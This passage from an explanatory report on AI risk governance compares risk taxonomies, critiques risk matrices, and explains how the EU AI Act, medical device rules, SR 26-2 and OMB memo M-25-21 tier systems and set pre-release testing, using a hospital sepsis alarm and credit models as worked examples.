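Drift is not one of these headings. The new drug is a change in the environment, its effect comes through machine learning, and it happens late in the system's life cycle, so three people could reasonably file it under three different headings. Brittleness is a failure of robustness, which is listed as an objective, and its usual source is machine learning. A contents list from DIN, the German standards body, labels both annexes "informative", meaning that they offer help and set no requirements.

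*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's catalogue of AI risks, which omits concept drift. The catalogue sorts risks by whether they originate in the training data, during use of the model ("inference"), in the output, or in "non-technical" matters such as governance. The closest entry is "poor model accuracy", which is attributed to bad engineering or to "changes to the model's expected inputs". That covers data drift, but someone who checks only for changed inputs would miss concept drift such as that caused by the new drug. The atlas grew out of work on generative AI, which may explain the gap.

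Brittleness, by contrast, fits several of IBM's entries. The failure on the ward with the odd blood analyser could be classed as "unrepresentative data" (a training data risk), "poor model accuracy" (an inference risk) or "unrepresentative risk testing" (a non-technical risk). "Evasion attack" also covers small changes to inputs, but only those that an attacker makes.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Concept drift | Brittleness |
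|---|---|---|---|
| Steimers and Schneider | Cause | Named, under complexity | Implied, under complexity |
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | Type of hazard or harm | Implied, in 7.3 | Described, in 7.3 |
| Slattery and colleagues, causes | Who, intent and timing | Unintentional, after release; "who" is unclear | Unintentional; timing is unclear |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Source, with objectives listed separately | No heading; fits three | No heading; robustness is an objective |
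| Bagehorn and colleagues | Where in the system the risk originates | Missing | Split between three entries |

These schemes differ because a failure has several parts, and each scheme classifies failures by a different part. For example, a new drug (the cause) makes a model (the place in the system) less accurate, and a patient gets treatment late (the harm). The schemes also use the same word for different parts. ISO/IEC 23894 treats fairness as an objective, while Steimers and Schneider treat it as a source of risk.

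No scheme is uniquely correct or sure to be complete. Steimers and Schneider judged their technical list complete after comparing it with research, draft law and the work of an ISO/IEC committee. They then checked it against fatal accidents and found they had left out hardware. The MIT team has not tested whether outside users would classify new risks in the same way, and its database contains no likelihoods or severities. A taxonomy can therefore help a hospital fill in the top rows of an entry, but the hospital has to supply the numbers and name the owner.

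### Mistakes in writing entries

Model drift is a cause, and nobody can rate its severity without knowing what it leads to. If sepsis becomes rarer, the drift is mostly a nuisance to nurses, while the new drug leads to 60 more missed cases a year. Even so, the most common temptation is to copy the label "model drift" from a taxonomy and log it as a risk. An entry that reads only "drift: likely, moderate" covers both cases, and its owner can't tell from it what to watch. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) warns that when a framework describes risk abstractly, assessors have to define it themselves, and their assessments may be incomplete and inconsistent. A simple remedy is to write each entry as a sentence with a cause, an event and a consequence, such as "Because doctors adopt a new drug, the alarm may miss more cases, and patients may get treatment late."

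Another mistake is to count one failure twice. The hospital's data team might log "poor model accuracy" and its patient safety team "late treatment of sepsis", each with an expected loss of 12 cases. A manager who added the entries would get 24 instead of 12. Brittleness could be counted three times, because three of IBM's entries fit it. On the ward with the odd analyser, the alarm misses 12 of 15 cases when it should miss about three, which is about nine extra misses. Logging those nine under all three entries would give a total of 27, but the ward has only 15 cases a year. A useful test is whether one repair would remove the loss in both entries. Recalibrating the analyser would not fix the problem with the new drug, so those two risks should have separate entries even though both lead to missed sepsis.

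Splitting a risk too finely causes the opposite problem. Suppose the hospital replaced its entry for a 20% chance of drift with five entries, each covering a different drug and listing a 4% chance of the same effect. The total expected loss would still be about 12, but each entry would show only 2.4 and look too unlikely to address.

A failure can also lack an owner because it arises from the combination of the data, the model and its use. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with different roles join and leave as an AI system develops, so no single role is likely to know the whole system. In the case of the new drug, the alarm misses 60 more patients even though the supplier, the data team and the doctors have each done their job: the model has not changed, the readings are correct, and the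 drug works.

Piorkowski and colleagues suggest mapping each risk to every part of the system that contributes to it, and to the stage and role in which someone can identify it. Their suggestion is meant for general-purpose models with many uses, but the hospital has the same problem with its single-purpose alarm. The map shows whom to ask about a risk, but it doesn't assign an owner. The owner should be someone on the clinical side, because the harm appears there and only the hospital can take the alarm out of use immediately. The contract should require the supplier to help.

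### The dispute over risk matrices

Many organisations rate risks with a grid called a risk matrix instead of calculating expected losses. They place each risk in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, and the matrix combines the two into a rating such as low, medium or high. Tony Cox criticised this practice in a 2008 article, "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?". According to Talbot (2018), Cox argued that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, gives very different risks the same rating, and sometimes rates a smaller risk above a larger one.

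Suppose, for example, that the hospital calls a risk "likely" if its yearly chance is above 50% and "severe" if it would cause more than 50 extra missed cases. A risk that is both is rated high, one that is only likely or only severe is rated medium, and one that is neither is rated low. The figures for drift and the other two risks are invented.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Extra missed cases | Rating | Expected loss |
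|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server outages | 70% | 5 | Medium | 3.5 |
| Late blood results after a laboratory upgrade | 40% | 35 | Low | 14 |
| Undetected drift from a new drug | 20% | 60 | Medium | 12 |

Late blood results have the lowest rating of the three risks but the highest expected loss. The ratings therefore get both comparisons with the other risks wrong, while tossing a coin for each would get one right on average. Drift and server outages have the same rating, although the expected loss from drift is more than three times as high.

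The matrix performs so badly here because the more likely risks are less severe. Outages are likely enough to be rated medium, but they do so little harm that the expected loss is small. Late blood results are moderately likely and moderately severe, so their expected loss is larger, but they fall just below the cut-offs for both likelihood and severity. Eight to Late (2009), a blog post that explains Cox's mathematics, notes that this pattern is quite common because many organisations face a mix of frequent small problems and rare large ones.

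More bands would help in this case but would not solve the problem, because two almost identical risks can always fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Designers can limit the effect by never placing a cell with the highest rating next to one with the lowest. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the bands with numerical ranges and probability distributions.

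For the drift entry, the hospital could replace the single guess of 20% with a low estimate of 5%, a best estimate of 20% and a high estimate of 50%. A triangular distribution, which rises linearly from the low estimate to the best estimate and then falls linearly to the high one, has a mean of (5 + 20 + 50) ÷ 3, or 25%. The expected loss would then be 15 cases. The single guess was too low because it ignored that the high estimate is further from 20% than the low estimate is.

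Talbot defends risk matrices but grants that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. The best argument for matrices is that they only have to help people decide what to look at first. A committee with an hour to review 40 entries cannot estimate a probability distribution for each, and an expected loss of 12 missed cases may look more precise than it is if it rests on a guessed probability of 20%. A matrix also shows likelihood and severity separately. A 1% chance of 1,200 missed cases across a chain of hospitals has the same expected loss as a 20% chance of 60, but most boards would want to know about the 1,200-case risk first.

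This defence works when one risk is both more likely and more severe than another, since any sensible matrix will then rank them correctly or give them the same rating. It fails when the committee has to choose between a likely small loss and an unlikely large one, which is when the committee most needs help. The hospital could reasonably use a matrix to sort its 40 entries, as long as it makes a rough calculation before spending money or dismissing a risk near a boundary. The calculation for drift took one line. Its 20% may be wrong, but colleagues can see and dispute that estimate, which a "medium" rating would hide.

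### A separate register for AI

Hospitals already keep risk registers for patient safety, cybersecurity and finance, and organisations disagree about whether AI needs its own. In recent drafts, NIST favours fitting AI into the existing system. One draft lists AI risk as a type of information technology risk, alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chain risk. Another, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), explains how lower-level technology risk registers can feed an overall risk profile for senior managers. Slattery and colleagues recommend adding their taxonomies to existing risk management frameworks, and the OCC has declined to make AI a separate category of bank risk.

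The main argument for a shared register is that spending on the alarm leaves less money for other things. Managers need to compare 12 missed sepsis cases with the patients who fall or catch infections on the wards, and they can't do that if the alarm's risks are recorded in a document that only the data team reads. A shared register also makes it easier to notice when two teams have logged the same failure.

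People who want AI treated separately reply that ordinary risk managers will not think of its failures. Steimers and Schneider argue that existing software safety standards hardly apply to AI. Testers of ordinary software can often check values at the edges of the permitted range, but a learned model accepts too many combinations of inputs for that to be enough. Piorkowski and colleagues add that users may not know what the risks mean, so whoever helps them identify risks also has to explain those risks. For example, a nurse manager who has never heard of concept drift will not add it to the hospital's risk register, however good the register is.

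These arguments support a separate way of finding AI risks, but they do not require a separate register. The hospital could use an AI taxonomy to look for risks when it buys the alarm and after each major change, then enter them in the patient safety register, tagged as AI. The tag helps managers find weaknesses that systems share. If four models rely on the same blood analyser, a manager who filters by tag can see that replacing the analyser puts all four at risk.

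Filing the alarm under information technology, as NIST's scheme suggests, would be riskier. The servers and software would appear to work normally throughout the year in which the new drug kept the alarm from detecting sepsis, and the IT department would probably be the last to learn that doctors had started prescribing it.

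## How the stakes decide the amount of assurance

A hospital cannot test every AI system as closely as its sepsis alarm, because assurance, meaning the evidence and checks that justify relying on a system, takes up the time of clinicians and statisticians who have other work. Most risk frameworks therefore sort systems into tiers and require more assurance in the higher ones. The tier generally depends on the consequences of a system's errors. But frameworks differ in how they measure those consequences and whose losses they count, so a system can be in the top tier of one framework and outside the scope of another.

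### Device classes and the EU's two lists

Medical regulators used tiers long before AI. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Sepsis can kill, so the alarm might belong in class III, though its seller could argue for a lower class because nurses still check patients themselves. A notified body has to assess products in all three of these classes before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes and reviews those in class III most strictly.

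One of the AI Act's two routes into the high-risk category builds on such schemes. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must have an outside assessment under one of the safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act leaves a product's existing risk class unchanged. The alarm is therefore high-risk under the Act whether it is in class IIa or class III.

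The Digital Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". As Orrick explains, a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Components that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience no longer count, unless their failure would endanger people. The European Commission's draft, which uses the older definition, gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Although its purpose is to save energy, it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, whereas AI that only plans the heating schedule is not. Both results should still hold under the new definition, because lawmakers kept the test for dangerous failures.

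The draft counts missed detections, false alarms and drift as failures, but does not count purely financial loss as a danger. A bank's credit model therefore has to qualify as high-risk under the other route, Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. One of these uses is judging whether a person is creditworthy, and the full list spans eight areas, including employment, policing and access to essential services. According to the law firm William Fry, a system that judges creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does.

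The list of high-risk uses excludes models that assess only companies. A model that decides on a €20 million loan to a manufacturer is therefore not high-risk, although one that decides on a €2,000 loan to a nurse is. The European Commission applies this exclusion even when the bank checks the credit of an owner who is backing the company's loan.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or does preparatory work. A program that only checks whether a loan application is complete would probably qualify. A consumer credit model would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and judging someone's finances automatically is profiling. The model would still not be exempt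 if the bank had a loan officer approve each decision, since under the draft human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Splitting the model into modules would not help either, because the Commission would assess them together.

### Materiality in SR 26-2

American bank regulators rely on an assessment of each model rather than a list. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), a bank determines a model's materiality from its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. The bank then considers inherent risk, which rises with the model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and problems with its data.

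Suppose a bank uses one model to approve consumer loans worth $2 billion and another to predict how many staff each branch needs. The credit model is clearly material. The bank might call the staffing model immaterial, in which case it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. If the bank had a second $2 billion credit model that relied on more assumptions and only three years of data, the two credit models would be equally material, but the second would have more inherent risk and deserve harder testing.

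SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", such as losses, errors in financial statements and bad decisions by the bank. If the model wrongly refuses a good borrower, the bank loses some interest, but the borrower may lose a house. The borrower's loss affects the bank's rating of the model only if it costs the bank money, for example through a lawsuit or a fine. A hospital that applied this definition literally would value its 60 missed sepsis cases by their legal costs. The EU, by contrast, put consumer credit in Annex III because of its effect on the borrower. The consumer model is in the top tier of both schemes, but the company model from the EU example, with its much larger loans, could be highly material under SR 26-2 and not high-risk under the AI Act.

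### High-impact AI in US agencies

Federal agencies follow a third scheme, set out in the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as health, safety, civil rights or access to credit. The memorandum presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including patient diagnosis and risk assessment, federal loans and federal hiring, but an official can rebut the presumption in writing.

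An agency must either apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. The practices range from testing before use to giving people a chance to appeal. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB appears not to have replaced the memorandum by early December 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September still draws on it.

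The table compares the alarm with a consumer credit model under all four schemes.

| Scheme | What decides the tier | Sepsis alarm | Consumer credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device classes | Harm that a wrong decision could do to a patient | Class IIa or higher | Not a medical device |
| EU AI Act | Type of product or listed use | High-risk | High-risk |
| SR 26-2 | Exposure and purpose, then inherent risk | Outside, because a hospital is not a bank | Material if the loan book is large |
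| M-25-21 | Whether a significant decision rests mainly on the output | Presumed high-impact in a federal hospital, outside elsewhere | Presumed high-impact in a federal loan programme, outside at a private bank |

M-25-21 and the AI Act also treat human judgement differently. OMB says AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but agencies have relied on the words "principal basis" to treat some AI with human oversight as not high-impact. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports OPM's reasoning that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's result has supplied a separate justification for the decision. Quinn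 Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can still strongly influence who gets the job.

A veterans' hospital could use OPM's reasoning to argue that nurses' examinations, not the alarm, are the principal basis for treating sepsis. That is plausible for the 810 patients a year the alarm flags, because a nurse examines each of them, but the alarm prompts no examination of the other 5,190, who include the 60 missed cases. The argument also fits poorly with the memorandum's account of AI risk, which covers an application that "silently declines to take an action".

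### The argument from consequences

The case for sorting systems by consequences instead of technical complexity can be put in five premises.

1. Assurance takes limited time and money, so more for one system means less for another.
2. Assurance is worth the harm it prevents.
3. That harm depends on how many decisions a system affects, how many errors the checks prevent and how much damage each error does.
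4. An organisation can estimate the number of decisions and the damage per error from the system's intended use, but it learns the error rate only by testing.
5. Complexity affects how likely errors are and how hard they are to find, but not how much damage each one does.

It follows that an organisation should first decide how much assurance a system needs from its consequences, and only then consider complexity. The third premise can be written as

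harm prevented = N × (e₀ − e₁) × h

where N is the number of decisions a year, e₀ and e₁ are the error rates without and with the checks, and h is the harm per error. Suppose that testing uncovers a fault that would have cut the alarm's sensitivity from 80% to 60%. With 300 sepsis cases a year, fixing it prevents 60 missed cases. Suppose also that a large language model drafts 600 items a year for the hospital's staff newsletter, and checks cut its error rate from 15% to 5%. That prevents 60 errors too, but they are misspelt names and wrong canteen hours. The language model is probably far more complex than the alarm, and almost nobody would spend as much on checking it.

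The fourth premise is a little too strong, because complexity gives some indication of the error rate before anyone runs a test. A nurse can check by hand an alarm that adds up points for abnormal readings, while a neural network doing the same job could have a hidden shortcut or a weakness on one ward. Checks are likely to find more problems in the neural network, so it should get more of them. SR 26-2 allows for this through inherent risk. The AI Act's high-risk category does not, since it would include a sepsis alarm whether it ran on a small neural network or a far larger one. Still, harm per error can range from a typo to a death, and differences in complexity will rarely outweigh that. The argument therefore supports putting consequences first, but not ignoring complexity.

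A simple rule that controls payments is a harder case for the frameworks. For example, a benefits office might stop payments to anyone whose declared income differs from tax records by more than 10%. If it screens 100,000 people and wrongly stops payments of €600 a month to 1% of them, 1,000 people lose a total of €600,000 a month. Judged by its consequences, the rule belongs in a high tier. But SR 26-2 excludes rule-based processes with no statistical or economic theory behind them, and M-25-21 excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules. The AI Act probably excludes the rule too, because its definition of AI requires a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs.

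These exclusions can reasonably be defended, because anyone can read the rule and testers can try incomes just above and below the 10% line. But reading the rule will not show that the tax records are a year out of date. If the office instead used machine learning to choose the 10% from past cases, M-25-21 would probably apply, even though the claimants' losses would be the same. OMB says that no system is too simple to count as AI. The exclusions therefore limit what the frameworks cover, but the office still has good reason to test the rule as if it were high-impact.

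The tier of a system that only drafts text should depend on what readers do with the text and how likely they are to notice a mistake. The same complex model could write a newsletter or summarise patients' records for doctors. The Department of Veterans Affairs rates a use called "Summarization of Clinical Data" as high-impact, according to GovExec (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services decided that a tool that extracts facts from notices about children separated from their parents is not high-impact, on the ground that its output is not a principal basis for decisions.

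### Who sets the tier

Organisations usually classify their own systems, and a low tier saves them work. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that HHS rated only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact in 2025. HHS presumed 13 more to be high-impact and then ruled them out. Veterans Affairs rated 59% of its uses as high-impact, the Justice Department 36% and Homeland Security 23%. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in the stakes, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and much of HHS funds research or pays for care. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and Anex-Ries pointed out that its published justifications were only two sentences long.

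A central office could not easily classify every use itself. Agencies reported 3,611 uses that year, of which 445 (about 12%) were high-impact, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Letting outsiders check the classification is more practical. Under the AI Act, providers classify their own systems, but national authorities supervise them and can compare the stated purpose with the sales material. Under the European Commission's draft, a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes a high-risk use.

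Even when an AI use is classified correctly, a waiver can remove the requirements that follow. Homeland Security's new directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Wilkinson. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Bowman noted that it doesn't require independent review or an expiry date.

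Lists can also go out of date. Annex III is exhaustive, so a dangerous new use is not high-risk under Article 6(2) until the Commission adds it. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a new act of parliament. The American list only sets presumptions, and the general definition applies to anything missing from it. That list can also shrink, and Brookings notes that the 2025 version dropped two earlier entries, on election infrastructure and on copying a person's likeness without consent. A general definition handles new uses better, but the dispute over "principal basis" shows how easily an agency can argue that a use falls outside it. For a familiar use such as consumer credit, where nobody doubts the stakes, a fixed list probably protects people better.

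The most serious objection is that systems that look harmless individually can fail together. Suppose a bank has 30 small mortgage models, each covering $20 million of loans, and considers all of them immaterial. If they all use the same forecast of house prices, one bad forecast affects $600 million of loans. If each model has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the bank should expect an average of 0.3 failures a year, whether or not the models share a forecast. But if they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is practically zero, whereas if they fail exactly when the shared forecast does, there is a 1% chance that all 30 fail together.

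SR 26-2 calls this aggregate risk and advises banks to assess it alongside the risk of each model, looking for shared data, assumptions and methods. M-25-21 rates each use separately, so it would miss this risk. The AI Act's rule on linked systems covers modules that contribute to the same decision, but not separate products that share a data source. A bank can address the problem by treating the forecast as a model in its own right, with an exposure of $600 million. A hospital could do the same with a blood analyser that supplies several low-tier systems. This works only for connections the organisation knows about, and sellers often keep the data and methods behind their models secret.

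## What must be shown before release

Before anyone switches on the sepsis alarm, its seller and the hospital need evidence that it works well enough for its tier. The evidence expected under the frameworks is broadly similar, and the table lists it in the order an organisation would normally collect it. The entries for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) come mostly from Measure 2, its category on system evaluation. M-25-21 is the White House memorandum for federal agencies.

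| Step | What it means for the sepsis alarm | Frameworks that ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and pass marks | Adult admissions, with minimum results written down before the test | AI Act Article 9; SR 26-2 (purpose); AI RMF Map 1 |
| Data checks | Missing readings, wrong labels, patients unlike the hospital's own | AI Act Article 10; SR 26-2 |
| Held-out and out-of-time tests | Records set aside, then a later year that the developers never used | SR 26-2; AI RMF Measure 2 in general terms |
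| Stress and subgroup tests | Shifted blood readings, younger patients, single wards | AI Act Articles 13 and 15; AI RMF Measure 2 |
| Test at the site of use | The alarm runs on the wards but nobody sees its alerts | M-25-21; AI RMF Measure 2 |
| Independent review | Someone who did not build the alarm looks for faults | SR 26-2; AI RMF Measure 1; AI Act Article 43 for some systems |
| Documentation | A file that lets an outsider follow and repeat the tests | AI Act Articles 11 and 17; SR 26-2; AI RMF Measure 2 |
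| Sign-off | A named person accepts the remaining risk | AI Act declaration of conformity; M-25-21; AI RMF Manage 1 |

### Pass marks and data checks

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. Setting the pass mark first matters because test results vary by chance. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the sepsis model, each of which would catch 75% of cases in the long run, and tests them all on the same 60 held-out cases. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of them will typically catch about 85%. If the developer then sets the pass mark at 80%, that version will pass even though it would catch only 75% of cases in the long run.

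The usual remedy is to choose a version using one set of records and test it once on another. The AI Act calls the first set "validation" data, a narrower sense of the word than checking that a system is fit for its purpose.

Under Article 10, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Some systems are not trained, such as an alarm that adds up points using a formula doctors wrote. For these, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, applies these requirements only to the data used in testing.

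When a disease is rare, even a low rate of errors in the test labels can make a model's measured sensitivity much too low. If clerks wrongly record sepsis for 2% of the 5,700 patients who do not have it, the records will contain 114 false cases in addition to the 300 real ones. The alarm would flag 240 of the real cases and about 11 of the false ones, so its measured sensitivity would be 61% instead of 80%. Having doctors recheck a sample of the labels would reveal the error and cost far less than rebuilding a working model.

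### How many cases a test needs

A test on a limited number of patients gives only an estimate of the alarm's sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is p, the number of sepsis cases needed to estimate it to within d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

With p at 0.8 and d at 0.05, n is 246 sepsis cases. The hospital has 25 a month, so it would need about ten months of admissions, or 4,920 patients. Estimating the 90% specificity to the same margin would require only 139 patients without sepsis, who arrive in about nine days. The length of the test therefore depends on the sensitivity estimate. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many cases and more than three years.

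The held-out fifth of one year's records contains only 60 cases, so if the alarm catches 80% of them, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. A later year's 300 cases would narrow that to 4.5 points. But if the alarm caught 82% of the held-out cases and 78% of the later ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Setting a pass mark requires still more cases. Suppose the whole 95% range must lie above 75%. With 246 cases, an alarm whose true sensitivity is 80% would have to score at least 80% in the test, which it would do only about half the time. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the hospital would need about 700 cases, or 28 months of admissions. The hospital could get that many at once by running the alarm on old records, but these might no longer resemble current patients.

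Subgroup tests have fewer cases. In the earlier example, 100 of the year's 300 sepsis patients were 65 or younger, and the alarm caught 60 of them. Estimating that 60% to within 5 points would take 369 younger patients, or nearly four years of data. But one year's 100 cases would give a margin of just under 10 points, enough to show that the alarm works much worse for these patients than for the older group, where it catches 90%. Small subgroup tests can detect large differences but may miss smaller ones, so a tester should not treat finding no difference as evidence that the groups are equal.

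### Claims about rare failures

Some failures should almost never happen. The hospital might want to know, for instance, that the software fails to score a patient at all in fewer than 1 in 10,000 admissions. As before, n independent trials with a true failure rate of p will all be clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

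For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting the claim of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure, which is five years of admissions. If one failure occurred, it would take about 47,000 trials.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American road crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the developers would have replaced the software many times by then.

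The rule fails when trials are not independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials are ten scores for each of 3,000 patients. If the software cannot read a patient's record at nine o'clock, it probably cannot read it at ten. Statisticians often allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 trials count as about 5,450 independent ones, and the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,800. If ρ is 1, they count as 3,000.

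The same correction applies to the sensitivity test. If the 246 cases come from ten wards and results within a ward have a correlation of just 0.05, the margin grows from 5 to 7.4 points.

The formula does not cover conditions that never occurred in the trials, such as the ward with its own blood analyser. Simulation has the same weakness. A program can generate 30,000 variants of a patient's readings in minutes, but they all derive from one patient and differ only in ways the programmer thought of.

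### Testing at the site of use

A silent trial is the most direct way to find out how the alarm performs on the hospital's own wards. The alarm scores current patients through the live data feeds, but staff do not see the alerts. Someone later compares the alerts with the final diagnoses. Sensitivity is harder to measure after release, because doctors can then act on the alerts and their actions distort the results.

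During a ten-month silent trial, the alarm would catch about 20 cases a month without alerting anyone, and nurses would not find all of those in time on their own. A shorter trial may be a sensible compromise if the alarm has already done well on old records. In three months the hospital would see 75 sepsis cases, and it could decide in advance to stop if the alarm catches fewer than 53. This rule would stop an alarm whose true sensitivity on these wards was 60% about 96% of the time, but would stop one with the promised 80% only about 2% of the time. The shorter trial could not confirm the 80% precisely, but it would probably reveal a broken data feed or a badly mismatched threshold.

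The hospital needs a pilot on a few wards to learn what nurses will do with the alerts, because a silent trial cannot show this. During the pilot, it can check whether staff respond to alerts and whether they keep examining patients who have none.

The frameworks make different organisations responsible for testing. M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, even if they bought the system and cannot see its code. SR 26-2 advises banks to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and to analyse its results to check that it remains fit for their purpose. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for most testing, which it does once before selling the product to many hospitals. A hospital that only uses the alarm must follow the instructions and monitor it, but the Act does not require the hospital to test its accuracy locally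 first. The Epic studies suggest that this is a serious omission, because the threshold that caught 60% of cases differed greatly between hospitals.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act makes it easier to test high-risk systems in real conditions before release. Providers may run these tests alone or with future deployers, under an approved plan and with safeguards such as informed consent. The article originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III, but the European Union has extended it to AI in products such as medical devices. Other laws on testing those products still apply.

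### Independent review

Developers are poorly placed to find their own mistakes, because an assumption that seemed reasonable when they built a model usually still seems reasonable when they test it. The Federal Reserve describes two main parts of validation in SR 26-2:

- **Conceptual soundness** is about whether the design makes sense. A reviewer of the sepsis alarm would ask why a doctor's order for a lactate test raises the score, and what would happen at a hospital that tests everyone.
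- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what later happened. For the alarm, this means comparing alerts with final diagnoses.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the organisation to get them fixed. A junior analyst on the developers' own team might have the expertise but would probably lack the independence and standing.

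SR 26-2 is less firm than its predecessor, SR 11-7, about who should validate a model. SR 11-7 said in 2011 that validation should generally be done by people who did not develop or use the model and had no stake in its approval. SR 26-2 says that quality depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is reasonable for small banks, where a separate validation team might be one person without the expertise to review the models. But it also makes it easier for a large bank to let developers and reviewers share a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. SR 26-2 mentions conflicting incentives between the two groups but leaves the bank to deal with them.

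British and Canadian regulators expect more. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, published SS1/23 in 2023. SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, makes independent validation one of its five principles and expects a bank to name a senior manager responsible for the overall framework. A bank may use a model before validation only as a temporary exception that senior managers approve. In the same situation, SR 26-2 asks a bank to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to consider extra controls, but it doesn't specify who must agree or when the arrangement should end.

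Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. From 1 May 2027 it will apply to insurers as well as banks, whatever their size, and it explicitly covers AI and machine learning. OSFI expects reviewers to be independent of a model's developers and to review riskier models more intensively. The British and Canadian regulators use the expectations in SS1/23 and E-23 in supervision, though neither document is a statute. The American agencies, by contrast, say that departing from SR 26-2 will not in itself bring criticism.

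### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the type of system determines whether an outside organisation takes part.

A company that sells a consumer credit model assesses the model itself. According to the text of the Act on Springlex (2024), this applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III and involves no notified body. Under the "internal control" procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the company checks its quality management system and technical file, confirms that it developed the model as the file describes, and signs a declaration of conformity. It can then begin selling the model.

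The remaining area is biometrics, such as face recognition. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, providers of these systems can choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's "common specifications". Otherwise, a notified body has to assess the system.

The sepsis alarm is assessed as a medical device, so a notified body would check it under device law and the AI Act together. The Digital Omnibus specifies which parts of the Act's outside assessment apply. The notified body can examine the training and testing data, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. Because notified bodies are scarce, the European Union lets those already approved under product laws assess AI for now, if they have the relevant expertise and apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January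 2028.

Whatever the route, Article 11 requires companies to prepare the technical file before release. The file includes the test methods, the metrics, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 17 requires written procedures for testing, data management and accountability. Small and medium-sized companies can use a shorter form for the file, and notified bodies must accept it. The Omnibus also lets companies scale their procedures to their size, but they must still meet the same level of protection.

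Self-assessment is quick, and the provider knows its system better than any inspector. But nobody outside the provider has to review a credit model's test results before lenders use it to decide on loans. Authorities can demand the test records later, and the threat of a fine gives the provider a reason to keep them accurate. Fines deter only if authorities check often enough, and a borrower who was refused a loan can't easily find out that the testing was poor.

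### The state of the harmonised standards

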